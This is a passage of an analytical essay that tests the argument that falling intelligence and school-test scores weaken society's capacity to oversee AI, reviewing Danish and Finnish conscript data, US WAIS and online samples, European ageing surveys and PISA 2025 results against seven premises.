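# What trends in population cognitive test scores can and cannot tell us about society's capacity to oversee AI

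## The argument from falling test scores to weaker oversight of AI

For most of the 20th century, each generation in the industrialised world scored higher on intelligence tests than the last, by about three IQ points a decade. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who did the most to document it. Since the 1990s, average scores on some tests have stopped rising or have fallen in several rich countries, a change researchers call the reverse Flynn effect. Some people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) see the falls as a warning. They argue that a society that reasons less well will be worse at noticing when AI systems go wrong and at correcting them.

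A detailed version of the argument appeared in 2026, in an essay on the preconditions of gradual disempowerment posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing AI risk and other causes. Its author claims that "societal cognition", roughly the public's ability to understand what is happening and act on it, had already weakened before society came to depend on AI, as had the ability of institutions to correct problems. Test results are a small part of the case. The author cites a 2016 literature review by Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn for the reversal of the Flynn effect, a 2026 report on a "learning recession" in American schools, and a survey in which the share of US adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Most of the remaining evidence concerns the history of American schooling, news media and government.

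In an opening note, the author describes the essay as a synthesis by someone fairly new to AI safety who wants criticism. The author grants that literacy is only an indicator of societal cognition, not a measure of it, and that the changes in schools, media and government may have been reasonable responses to constraints. The author concludes that if the decline is real, forecasts that assume a healthy starting point should be re-examined.

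The author asks why nobody else seems to have made the argument, and suggests that the difficulty of recognising the decline may itself be part of the decline. That is possible, but a claim that gains support from people's failure to notice it is very hard to refute. The case has to rest on evidence that could have come out the other way. Test scores are worth examining closely because they meet that condition.

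### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The essay amends an argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control through a long run of small improvements in AI, without the abrupt seizure of power by an AI system described in more familiar accounts of AI catastrophe. At present the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people. Firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, so neither can ignore people for long. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence. The losses then compound, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change in turn affects politics and the economy. Eventually people permanently lose their influence over the systems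 they live in.

The forum essayist accepts most of this argument but disputes its starting point. The first of the six claims in the paper is that societal systems are "fairly aligned", meaning they broadly produce outcomes people want. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues add that they do not think these systems are just or fully satisfy human preferences; their point is that AI threatens whatever alignment exists. The essayist finds the footnote less confident than the claim, and asks how much alignment would count as healthy.

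The footnote resolves more of this objection than the author acknowledges. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the direction of change. If AI removes institutions' reasons for serving people, matters get worse whether the starting point is good or mediocre. A lower starting point would affect how much time there is to respond and how hard it would be to recover.

The size of that change depends on how fast capacity is being lost. A second paper that the essay criticises, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026), describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) They hand over more decisions, lose the expertise to contest them, and drop below a threshold from which recovery costs more than any of them will pay.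 In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity reaches the threshold in 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, and in 25 to 35 years with standard countermeasures such as procedures for contesting decisions.

These figures come from a model, not from measurements, but a similar, simpler calculation shows the effect of the starting level. If capacity shrinks by a constant 3.8% a year and the threshold is half the initial level, capacity reaches the threshold after about 18 years. If capacity starts 10% lower and the threshold stays the same, it takes about 15 years. Halving the rate of loss would add 18 years. The starting level therefore matters, but less than the rate. The essay's argument depends on whether a fall in test scores corresponds to a 10% loss of capacity, a 1% loss or none.

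Other writers have made related arguments without relying on test scores. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes society's declining capacity to handle AI's long-term risks to overload, which can occur without any loss of cognitive ability. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that the main danger is cultural, because cultural displacement affects the values by which people would recognise that they were losing influence. *Epistemic erosion*, another forum essay, treats the individual mind as a channel that underlies the economy, culture and the state. *I started with a workplace question* begins with employees who outsource their judgement to AI, and asks what would follow if governments and courts did the same.

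In that last account, the decline follows the adoption of AI, as people stop practising the skills they have delegated. Old test scores are relevant to the essay on preconditions because it places the decline before adoption, and chatbots cannot have caused a fall that began in the 1990s.

### What oversight capacity means

Oversight capacity is the ability of people and institutions to notice when an AI system is wrong or harmful, decide what to do, and carry out the correction. For example, if a benefits agency's AI system starts rejecting valid claims, someone has to spot the pattern, perhaps a caseworker or an outside auditor. Someone then has to decide whether the errors are bad enough to suspend the system. To suspend it, the agency needs legal authority, a contract that allows suspension, and enough trained staff to process claims by hand.

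The kind of reasoning that intelligence tests sample plausibly helps people spot the pattern and weigh the decision, but it helps much less with the contract or the staffing. Kulveit and colleagues discuss oversight boards that lose real control, which can happen however clever the members are.

### Seven premises

A commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Gradual disempowerment*, wished for more concreteness in the empirical claims behind the thesis. The same request applies to the argument from test scores. Written out in steps, it needs seven premises:

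1. Average scores fell.
2. The fall is not due to a change in who took the tests.
3. The fall reflects a loss of ability, and not a change in what the tests measure.
4. Whatever caused the fall is still at work.
5. The fall reaches the people who oversee AI, and not only the average person.
6. People with more of the ability that the tests measure are better at oversight.
7. Institutions do not make up for the loss.

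The argument depends on all seven premises, so a reader can find each one likely and still doubt that all of them are true. Someone who is 90% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 48% confident in the whole set (0.9⁷). At 80% confidence in each, that falls to 21%. These percentages describe how far the test scores support the conclusion, which could still be true for other reasons. For example, a regulator could lose its best staff to budget cuts even while test scores are rising.

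The forum essay supports premise 1 with citations, but covers the intelligence test record in one sentence. It does not address whether the mix of test-takers changed or whether the tests still measured the same thing, so premises 2 and 3 are assumptions.

The author only partly supports premise 4, by proposing causes for the trouble in American schools. Between 2012 and 2015, US policy moved away from No Child Left Behind, a law that held schools to account for their test results. The Harvard education researcher Thomas Kane has compared the change to switching off an early warning system. Schools also adopted digital devices before there was good evidence that they helped children learn. Even if these explanations are right, they are mostly American and mostly recent. American school law cannot explain why average scores among Danish conscripts began to fall around 1998.

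The author does little more than assert premises 5 and 6. He or she reasons from the public's literacy to the competence of the institutions that check power on its behalf, and describes literacy as one sign of the abilities those institutions depend on. The essay contains no evidence about the people who regulate, audit or operate AI systems, or about how well people with different test scores do such work.

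The author spends the most effort on premise 7, which concerns institutions. In 1987 the US government repealed the Fairness Doctrine, a rule meant to make broadcasters present public issues fairly, and a 1996 law loosened the limits on how many media outlets one company could own. The author also relies on a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They found that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses.

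This is evidence about whom the US government serves. The essay's author concedes that it points to a government that serves a few people effectively, rather than one that is incapable. Also, American IQ scores were still rising during the years that Gilens and Page studied. If the government was unresponsive to its citizens then, falling scores were not the reason, and the rise was not enough to prevent it.

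### How an IQ score works

Testing premises 1 to 3 requires some knowledge of how psychologists construct the scores. A test-taker's raw score is usually the number of questions answered correctly, which means little by itself. To give it meaning, the test's publisher first gives the test to a reference sample chosen to represent the population, a step called norming. The publisher then sets the sample's average to 100 and its standard deviation to 15. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average; on most tests about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of it, in this case between 85 and 115. The conversion is

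IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) ÷ sample standard deviation.

Suppose the reference sample averages 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8. Somebody with 48 correct answers is one standard deviation above average and gets an IQ of 115. Twenty years later, the publisher gives the same questions to a new sample, which averages 43.2. On the old norms, the new sample's average IQ is 106. The publisher then resets the scale so that 43.2 correct answers corresponds to an IQ of 100, and a person with 48 correct answers gets 109 instead of 115.

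Because of this resetting, a country's average IQ on freshly normed tests is always about 100, so it cannot show a trend. Researchers recover the trend by holding the test fixed. They can give an old test to a new sample, as in the example, or have one group take both the old and new versions and compare the scores. Some European armies gave the same test to young men for decades and kept the raw scores, which makes for a simpler record. A reverse Flynn effect appears in such data when a later group does worse than an earlier one on identical questions.

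The total long-run gains in scores can look strange. The psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that Americans in 1932 would have averaged about 80 on the norms of 1997, and that nearly a quarter of them would have appeared "deficient". Few people believe that a quarter of Americans then had an intellectual disability. In 1987 Flynn concluded that the tests must measure a narrow kind of abstract problem-solving with little practical significance, because he saw no cultural renaissance to match the gains. By 2012 he had replaced this view with a more refined one, but the puzzle also applies to falling scores. Anyone who doubts that a 20-point rise made the United States far better at governing itself needs a reason to think that a fall of a few points makes a country worse at it.

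Researchers compare changes across tests with different scales using the effect size d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On an IQ scale, d = 0.2 is 3 points, which is small relative to the differences between individuals. If scores follow a bell curve and the average falls by 3 points, 42% of the later group will still score above the earlier group's average, compared with 50% of the earlier group.

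A single IQ figure also combines different abilities. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems. Psychologists often test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. Crystallised ability is learned knowledge and skills, such as vocabulary. The two can change separately, and over the 20th century fluid scores rose about twice as fast as crystallised ones.

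People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called the general factor, or g. A lower overall score does not by itself mean that g has fallen. If the overall score is the average of three subtests, a 6-point drop in vocabulary will lower it by 2 points even if the other two don't change. A fall in g should lower all three, with the largest drops on the subtests most closely related to g.

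Finally, a trend can run across birth cohorts or across test years. A birth cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years. Conscripts take the tests at about the same age, so each test year corresponds to one cohort. For example, 18-year-olds tested in 2000 were born around 1982. A survey of adults aged 16 to 65 covers about fifty birth years, and only around 12% of them are replaced over six years. The arrival of young adults with weaker skills therefore can't explain most of a sharp change in such a survey within a few years. The change might instead reflect a real shift at all ages, a difference in who took part, or a difference in how the survey was run.

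The distinction affects when a fall in scores could show up among the people in charge. The conscripts of 2000 turned about 44 in 2026, old enough to run a regulator. Most 18-year-olds tested in 2025 will not hold senior posts until the 2040s or later.

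## What intelligence test records show, country by country

The forum essay on preconditions cites a single review of intelligence tests to support premise 1, that average scores fell. The records come from armies, test publishers, a personality website and a survey of older people, and they do not all show the decline known as the "reverse Flynn effect".

### A century of gains

Researchers have documented the rise in scores far better than the fall. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples with almost 4 million people from 31 countries, covering 1909 to 2013. Full-scale scores, meaning totals across a whole test, rose by 0.28 IQ points a year, or about 29 points over the period. Fluid scores rose by 0.41 points a year, spatial scores by 0.30 and crystallised scores by 0.21. Adults gained more than children.

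The gains slowed in the later decades. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austria from 2005 to 2018, notes that phases of rapid growth alternated with near standstills throughout the century. Flynn did not expect the rise to last forever.

If a country's gains drop from three points a decade to one, its average is still rising. Some of the evidence for the end of the Flynn effect, including the newest American data, shows this kind of slowdown rather than a decline.

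### Danish conscripts

Denmark has one of the longest records of a reversal. Danish men must appear before a draft board when they turn 18, and since 1957 the boards have used an intelligence test with the same 78 questions, which cover logical, verbal, numerical and spatial ability. Scores on it correlate at 0.82 with scores on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a leading IQ test for adults, so the two tests measure much the same thing.

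Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues (2021), in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, studied the 1,556,770 men born between 1940 and 2000 who came before a board. With the average for men born in 1940 set at 100, the average rose to 108.9 for men born in 1980 and then fell. By decade of birth, the changes were +3.8 points for the 1940s, +2.5 for the 1950s, +1.3 for the 1960s, +0.3 for the 1970s, −0.6 for the 1980s and −1.3 for the 1990s.

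That sequence is smooth partly because Hegelund and colleagues fitted a curve to the data. Complete scores exist only for men born in 1940–58 and 1987–2000, so they used the curve to estimate scores for the cohorts in between. The peak in 1980 is therefore an estimate, not an observed average. Earlier Danish studies, which used partial data, put the turning point at about the same time, so the date is plausible.

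The fall is small, about 1.9 points over two decades of births. The actual scores for the 1990s fall less steadily than the curve does. The average dropped 0.4 points between the 1990 and 1991 cohorts and another 1.0 between 1991 and 1992, then stayed flat. The one-point drop coincided with the move from paper booklets to computers. Without that drop, the total fall is about 0.9 points, or a tenth of the gain since the 1940 cohort.

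Medical exemptions bias the record in the opposite direction. Men with documented health problems can be exempted without appearing before a board, and the share exempted this way rose from 13% of men born in 1987 to around 20% of the youngest cohorts. These men tend to have characteristics associated with lower scores, so their absence may have kept the average up. If so, the flat stretch after 1992 hides a real decline. The averages alone cannot show which bias is larger. Either way, Danish men born in 2000 scored well above those born in 1940.

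### Finland and the other reported declines

The other Nordic armies also test their conscripts. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reviews 33 papers on these tests. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then declined. In Norway, arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall in the mid-1990s. In Sweden, visuospatial scores rose from the 1970s to the early 1990s while verbal scores stagnated. But the Swedish military has revised its test ten times since 1944, which makes it difficult to compare scores over long periods.

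Finnish conscripts' scores fell by 2.0 points between 1997 and 2009, or about 1.7 a decade, according to the summary of earlier research in Dworak, Revelle and Condon's *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (2023). The test dates from 1981 and has verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial parts. Its main weakness is that little is known about it outside the Finnish military. The only published property Wahlkrantz and Melin found is that people who retake the test get similar scores, which doesn't show whether the questions meant the same to a conscript in 2009 as in 1988. The test's coverage is also unclear, because the share of Finnish men who complete military service is about 88% in one source and about 33% in a later one. Wahlkrantz and Melin advise caution about trends from all the Nordic tests, because the armies keep so much about them confidential.

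The forum essay cites a review of reports like the Finnish one, *The negative Flynn Effect*. Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn (2016) searched for studies that showed a decline and met their standards for sample and method. They found nine, from seven countries, with losses of 0.38 to 4.3 points a decade. One of the larger losses was in France, where scores fell by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2009.

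A wider search in *What Causes the Anti-Flynn Effect?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) found 66 observations of decline from 13 countries, covering 302,234 people. The midpoints of those studies range from 1920 to 2007, so some declines occurred while scores were generally rising. An isolated fall in one country therefore does not by itself show that the long-term trend has reversed.

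Both searches looked only for declines and left out studies that found gains or no change, so they show that declines happen but not how common they are. To interpret the figure of "seven countries", a reader needs to know how many countries had good data and showed no decline. Neither the review's abstract nor the essay gives that number.

### Two American records that disagree

The United States has no conscript series like Denmark's. The largest recent record comes from the SAPA Project, a free online personality survey that includes some reasoning questions. Dworak and colleagues analysed the answers of 394,378 adults who grew up in the United States and took the survey between 2006 and 2018.

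The study compared people of the same age across years, for example 25-year-olds in 2006 with 25-year-olds in 2018, at each age from 18 to 60. The main score came from 35 questions on matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of shapes), letter and number series, and verbal reasoning. It fell by an average of 0.013 standard deviations a year, or about 2 IQ points a decade. After adjustment for education and gender, the fall was 3.5 points a decade.

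The falls were steepest among the youngest adults, aged 18 to 22, at 4.4 to 5.6 points a decade after adjustment. Verbal reasoning scores barely changed. Scores for three-dimensional rotation, in which people work out how a marked cube would look after turning, rose by 4.5 points a decade between 2011 and 2018, or by 2 points after adjustment.

A longer, 60-question score that includes the rotation questions appears to have fallen faster, by 5.1 points a decade after adjustment. This is steeper than the average trend in any of the four abilities that make up the score, one of which rose. The scoring may be responsible, because each person answered only a sample of the questions and was scored on the share they got right. Rotation questions are the hardest in the set, so if later participants received more of them, their scores would fall without any loss of ability. The 35-question score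 avoids this problem, so it is safer to use.

The main weakness of the SAPA record is that its participants were self-selected. About 65% were women, and more than a third were in college. The way people found the survey also changed. Dworak and colleagues think many early participants came through instructors, research conferences and academic websites, while later ones were more likely to come from social media and news articles. If the later participants were closer to the American average, scores would have dropped even with no change in the country as a whole. People who came for a personality test may also have put less effort into the puzzles over time. Neither explanation fits the rise in rotation scores, since weaker or less motivated participants should also have done worse on the rotation questions, which were the hardest.

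Dworak warned against concluding that Americans are becoming less intelligent. In Northwestern University's *Americans IQ scores are lower in some areas higher in one* (2023), she said that people might instead be "getting worse at taking tests", or at taking this kind of test.

The other American record comes from the publisher of the WAIS, which normed the fourth edition in 2007–08 and the fifth in 2023–24. The publisher gave both editions to 186 people aged 16 to 90, about a month apart, with some taking the old one first and others the new one. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the group averaged 101.6 on the old norms and 99.7 on the new ones, which implies that the average American had improved by 1.9 points, or 1.2 points a decade. The previous pair of editions had implied a gain of 2.6 points a decade. In a second comparison,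 98 people aged 16 took the WAIS-5 and the 2014 edition of the Wechsler test for children, and their scores also implied a gain of 1.2 points a decade.

The WAIS-5 result is therefore a slower rise, not a fall. Its weaknesses are the small groups and the changes to the test. The full-scale score now combines seven subtests instead of ten, and working memory and processing speed tasks make up 29% of it instead of 40%. Because trends differ between abilities, a new mix can change the total score. A pandemic also occurred between the two normings.

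*Digging In* (Trudel, Winter and Kaufman, 2025) breaks the same data down by ability. The adults gained between 1.0 and 1.7 points a decade on all five of the test's main scales. The 16-year-olds gained 3.0 points a decade in fluid reasoning but lost 1.8 in working memory and 1.2 in verbal comprehension. The paper regards these losses as a reversal and discusses smartphones and school closures as possible causes. With only 98 teenagers, though, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval runs from −3.9 to +0.3 for working memory and from −2.6 to +0.2 for verbal comprehension. Both intervals include zero, so there are too few data to establish a decline or its cause.

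The two American records conflict most clearly on matrix reasoning, which both test with similar puzzles. Scores among SAPA participants fell by 1.4 points a decade, or 2.1 after adjustment. On the WAIS, adults gained 2.2 points a decade, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.3. The periods largely overlap, so it is very unlikely that both results hold for Americans in general.

The WAIS deserves more weight on this point than the sample of 394,000 people, because its comparison is between two norming samples of more than 2,000 people each, which the publisher recruited to match the US population. The 186 people serve only to link the two editions. A very large sample reduces random error but does not correct for bias in who decides to take part.

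Two independent studies give some support for a fall in scores among young Americans and a fall in vocabulary. In a study of more than 10,000 adolescents, Platt and colleagues compared non-verbal scores from around 1989 with scores from the early 2000s. The overall average did not change, but 13-year-olds gained 2.3 points a decade while 18-year-olds lost 1.7. Teenagers with IQs of 130 or more gained 3.5 points a decade, while those at 70 or below lost 4.9. Twenge and colleagues found that American adults' vocabulary scores fell between 1974 and 2016, by about 1.2 points a decade after adjusting for education, age and birth cohort. Vocabulary scores fell at all ages at once, so the replacement of older generations by younger ones cannot explain the decline.

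### Attention and old age

Much public worry about declining minds concerns attention rather than reasoning. The best direct test so far of whether attention has declined is *No Age of Inattention* (Lesigang, Vetter and colleagues, October 2026). It used three attention tests that a publisher had normed on representative samples of Austrian adults between 2000 and 2004. In 2025, the researchers gave the tests to new samples of the same size (220, 267 and 325 people) with matching demographics.

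Selective attention, the ability to pick out what matters and ignore the rest, improved slightly (d = 0.12, or 1.8 points on an IQ scale). The ability to manage interference from conflicting information changed by no more than d = 0.06 in either direction. Sustained attention, the ability to concentrate on a task over time, appeared to decline (d = −0.27, or about 4 points). Most measures of accuracy improved a little.

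Samples of this size give a margin of error of roughly 0.15 to 0.19 on each comparison, so the gain in selective attention could be due to chance, while the loss in sustained attention probably is not. That loss averages a little under 2 points a decade over 21 to 25 years. It is relevant to oversight because people who monitor a mostly reliable machine have to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens. However, this is one result from one country, and an earlier meta-analysis of attention tests from 1990 to 2021, *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023), found that performance had improved over time.

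Scores have clearly risen among older Europeans. The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE) gives people aged 50 and over a few short tasks, most of which draw on executive function, the mental skills people use to control their attention and behaviour. Interviewers read out ten words and ask people to recall them immediately and again after a delay. They also ask people to name as many animals as they can in a minute and to do some simple sums. The data for 2005 to 2022 cover 128,610 people in 22 countries and include only each person's first interview, so that practice does not inflate the results. Immediate recall improved by 3.2 points a decade, delayed recall by 2.3, animal naming by 4.0 and the sums by about 1.

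These tasks are much cruder than an IQ test, and the mix of countries changed from one round to the next. The average number of words recalled fell from 5.4 in 2015 to 4.8 in 2017, then rose to 5.5 in 2020. The changing mix of countries is a more likely reason than a real decline and recovery in memory across Europe. Rates per decade can also mislead when the gap between rounds is short. For example, Luxembourg's modest gain between 2013 and 2015 converts to 14 points a decade.

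Even so, scores improved in most of the countries, and much of the improvement is associated with longer schooling. After adjustment for age and education, the yearly gain in word recall shrinks by about two-thirds and the gain in animal naming by half, while the gains in arithmetic become very small losses.

In the SHARE data, older Danes improved by 4.8 points a decade in immediate recall and 5.8 in animal naming, while Danish conscripts' scores were flat or falling over the same years. The two records are compatible because they follow different generations. A typical SHARE participant in 2005 was born around 1941, and one in 2022 around 1959. Danish conscript scores rose by about 6 points between those birth years, so the gains among older people are probably the 20th-century Flynn effect showing up as higher-scoring generations reach older ages. A population's scores can therefore be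 falling at age 19 and rising at age 64 in the same year, and no single trend describes every age group.

Trends also differ between abilities. Colom and colleagues found that Spanish university students in 2022 did better than those of 1991 in abstract reasoning and vocabulary, but worse in mental rotation and rote calculation. The SAPA result for mental rotation was the opposite. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population-Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that German secondary school pupils' scores in figural reasoning fell, although 20th-century gains on this type of task were especially large.

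Few studies have looked at people in demanding technical jobs, but *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* covers Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Their scores rose on all twelve subtests between 1992 and 2007. Verbal arithmetic scores rose by 2.37 points a year, or about 36 points over the 15 years, which is far too much to reflect a change in the general population. Selection, preparation or the small sample of about 170 people must account for most of that gain. On the three subtests with data up to 2016, scores fell by 3 points a decade for verbal analogies but rose for verbal fluency and memory for digits.

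### Outside Europe and the United States

Evidence from other countries is much sparser. According to the website Big Think, Flynn and Shayer reported that South Korea was gaining at twice the American rate and expected developing countries to keep gaining for some time. They also thought American gains were continuing at the historic rate, but the WAIS-5 results now contradict this. In China, Qi and Xiong (2023) reported an "upsurge" in cognitive ability from one birth cohort to the next. Researchers have described Australian scores as stagnant. Israel, the only non-European country in the SHARE data, gained slightly in word recall between 2005 and 2020 but lost 2.3 points a decade in animal naming. Some of the 66 declines that Woodley of Menie and colleagues collected come from Africa and South America.

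Winter and colleagues cite research suggesting that scores are rising in poorer countries and falling in richer ones, and so converging. If so, the world average could be rising while scores in the countries that build most of the advanced AI are flat or falling. The data are too sparse to be confident of this.

Even the century-long meta-analysis covered only 31 countries, about a sixth of the world's total, and many of those contributed a few samples rather than a continuous series. Long series that cover most of a generation and use largely the same test throughout come mainly from the armies of Denmark, Finland and Norway. Those three countries together have about 17 million inhabitants, and their armies tested only men for most of the period. School surveys such as PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, cover many more countries, but they measure what pupils have learned in particular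 subjects.

### What premise 1 can claim

The table converts the main results to IQ points per decade. For the SAPA data, figures in brackets are adjusted for education and gender.

| Record | People and period | Domain | Direction | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and Voracek | 31 countries, 1909–2013 | Full-scale IQ | Up | +2.8 |
| Hegelund and colleagues | Danish men born 1980–89 | Total score | Down | −0.6 |
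| Hegelund and colleagues | Danish men born 1990–99 | Total score | Down | −1.3, mostly at the switch to computers |
| Finnish conscripts | 1997–2009 | Total score | Down | −1.7 |
| Dutton and colleagues | Nine studies in seven countries | Various | Down (searched for declines only) | −0.4 to −4.3 |
| Dworak and colleagues | US online volunteers, 2006–2018 | 35-question total | Down | −2.0 (−3.5) |
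| Dworak and colleagues | US online volunteers, 2006–2018 | Verbal reasoning | Flat | +0.3 (−1.1) |
| Dworak and colleagues | US online volunteers, 2011–2018 | Three-dimensional rotation | Up | +4.5 (+2.0) |
| Winter and colleagues | US ages 16–90, 2007–2023 | Full-scale IQ | Up | +1.2 |
| Trudel and colleagues | US 16-year-olds, 2013–2023 | Fluid reasoning | Up | +3.0 |
| Trudel and colleagues | US 16-year-olds, 2013–2023 | Working memory | Unclear | −1.8 |
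| Lesigang and colleagues | Austrian adults, 2000–04 to 2025 | Selective attention | Up or flat | About +0.8 |
| Lesigang and colleagues | Austrian adults, 2000–04 to 2025 | Interference management | Flat | Within 0.4 of zero |
| Lesigang and colleagues | Austrian adults, 2000–04 to 2025 | Sustained attention | Probably down | About −1.8 |
| SHARE survey | Ages 50 and over, 22 countries, 2005–2022 | Immediate word recall | Up | +3.2 |
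| SHARE survey | Ages 50 and over, 22 countries, 2005–2022 | Verbal fluency (animal naming) | Up | +4.0 |

A limited form of Premise 1 is true. Since the 1990s, average scores have fallen in some rich countries, on tests of some abilities and mostly among young people, usually by a few points a decade or less. Over the same period, scores have risen on tests of other abilities, among older people and in other countries. The evidence does not support the broader claim that intelligence scores are falling across the developed world.

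The limited form is a problem for the forum essay, which describes institutional decline in the United States, because the most reliable evidence of falling intelligence scores comes from Nordic conscripts. For American adults, the record with the better sample shows scores still rising, but at less than half the earlier rate.

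## School and adult skills tests as evidence of decline

The most striking number in the forum essay, the rise in low literacy among American adults, comes from a test of learned skills. Scores on such tests have fallen further and more widely than scores on intelligence tests. The tests are also closer to what citizens and officials actually do, so they might support the oversight argument better.

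### What skills tests measure

Psychologists use intelligence tests to compare people's general mental ability, and many of the questions are puzzles that nobody teaches. Governments use achievement tests to find out what people have learned and whether they can apply it. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, runs two large international programmes. PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. PIAAC, also called the Survey of Adult Skills, tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Neither follows a school syllabus. Sawchuk (2026), in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, says that PISA emphasises solving problems and applying knowledge, while most American tests check whether pupils have learned the material for their grade.

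IQ test publishers reset the average, but the OECD keeps one scale from round to round by repeating some old questions, so a fall in the average is directly visible. The OECD also divides each scale into levels and describes what people at each level can do. According to its *Student performance in PISA 2025*, a pupil at Level 2 in science can find the evidence in a graph that supports a claim, while pupils at Levels 5 and 6 can detect flawed interpretations of data and assess the credibility of sources. A lost point on Raven's matrices can't be translated into everyday tasks in this way.

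People often treat the two kinds of test as one, partly because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern as g. Within countries, PISA science scores correlate at 0.87 with reading scores and 0.88 with mathematics scores. But a strong correlation across pupils in one year does not mean that average scores will move together over time. Since 2015 the average reading score in OECD countries has fallen four times as far as the average science score. A loss of general ability should have lowered both by similar amounts. The OECD also concludes that the uneven falls do not suggest a uniform erosion of skills.

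### PISA 2025

The OECD published the results of PISA 2025 on 8 September 2026. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part. The table shows how results changed across OECD countries in ten years. In science, pupils at the 10th and 90th percentiles are 258 points apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 100 if scores follow a bell curve. A fall of 28 points is therefore roughly d = 0.28, or 4 points on an IQ scale.

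| Subject | Change in average, 2015–2025 | Equivalent on an IQ scale | Share of pupils below Level 2 | Share of pupils at Levels 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −28 | About −4 | Up 10 percentage points | Down 2 percentage points |
| Mathematics | −22 | About −3 | Up 9 percentage points | Down 2 percentage points |
| Science | −7 | About −1 | Up 3 percentage points | No change |

These falls are larger than most of those in the conscript records, and PISA samples schools across each country instead of relying on volunteers. The OECD equates the reading loss to about a year and a half of learning, because 15-year-olds typically gain about 20 points a year. That rate varies a lot, and the OECD estimates that American pupils gain only about 12 reading points a year, so the same loss represents more of their schooling.

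The decline began before the pandemic and chatbots. Science scores peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012, while mathematics scores stayed near their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Among participants outside the OECD, reading fell by 16 points and mathematics by 8, while science was broadly stable. Not every country declined, and Türkiye's scores rose by more than 30 points in all three subjects.

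The United States, the subject of the forum essay, did better than most countries. On the OECD's fitted trends, American reading scores fell by 7 points over the decade, compared with 27 for the OECD as a whole, and American science scores rose by 4. In 2025 only three education systems outperformed the United States in reading. However, American reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025 alone, and the gap between the strongest and weakest American readers is now the largest of any participating country.

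Most of the decade's decline was among weaker pupils. In reading, the loss of two percentage points at the top is large relative to the few pupils who score at that level, but smaller than a uniform decline would have produced. If 9% of pupils had reached Levels 5 and 6 in 2015 and every pupil had then lost 28 points, the share would have dropped to about 5%, not 7%. In science, the top group did not shrink. This pattern matters if the people who oversee AI come mainly from the top of the distribution.

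Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores at the 90th percentile fell by 13 points, almost as much as the average. Pupils from socio-economically advantaged families lost 20 points and those from disadvantaged families lost 4. Even so, the gap between high and low scorers widened slightly, which means weak readers lost more than strong ones. Family background accounts for only about 12% of the variation in science scores, so the advantaged group includes many weak pupils.

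### Hasty reading and computational problem solving

PISA also records how pupils take the reading test. Near the start, they respond to simple written statements, and the OECD classifies those who answer quickly and wrongly as "hasty readers". According to the OECD's summary, their share was 9% in 2025, nearly double the 2018 figure. According to the main results chapter, it rose from almost 7% to 11%. The figures may differ because they average over different sets of countries. In both cases, about nine in ten pupils were not hasty readers.

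Pupils had particular trouble with longer texts. In the foreword to the results, the OECD calls the decline most troubling in evaluating information and making connections across sources. That was the pattern between 2018 and 2022. From 2018 to 2025, scores fell more evenly across types of task, although text length still made a difference.

Scores may have fallen because pupils read less well or because they cared less about the test. Pupils reported making less effort than in earlier rounds. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* tests one version of the second explanation, that teenagers now tire more quickly. PISA randomly assigns pupils to take reading in the first or second hour. Those who take it second score more than 10 points lower on average, but this gap has not grown since 2018, and in many countries the decline was steeper among pupils who took reading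 first. Fatigue therefore explains little of the trend, though pupils rushing from the start could still explain some of it.

The 2025 round included a new test of computational problem solving, in which pupils build and debug simple programs and run experiments on computer models. These tasks are closer to checking an automated system than anything in the reading test. About two-thirds of pupils in OECD countries reached Level 3, where they can build working programs and run basic controlled experiments, and 26% reached the top two levels. Only half both reached Level 3 and had basic proficiency in the three main subjects. Because the test is new, its results can't show whether the skill is rising or falling.

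The OECD also reports that 46% of pupils said they both check the credibility of sources and trust scientific evidence over common sense, which clearly bears on oversight. This figure is self-reported, and there is no earlier one to compare it with.

### Adults' skills in 2023

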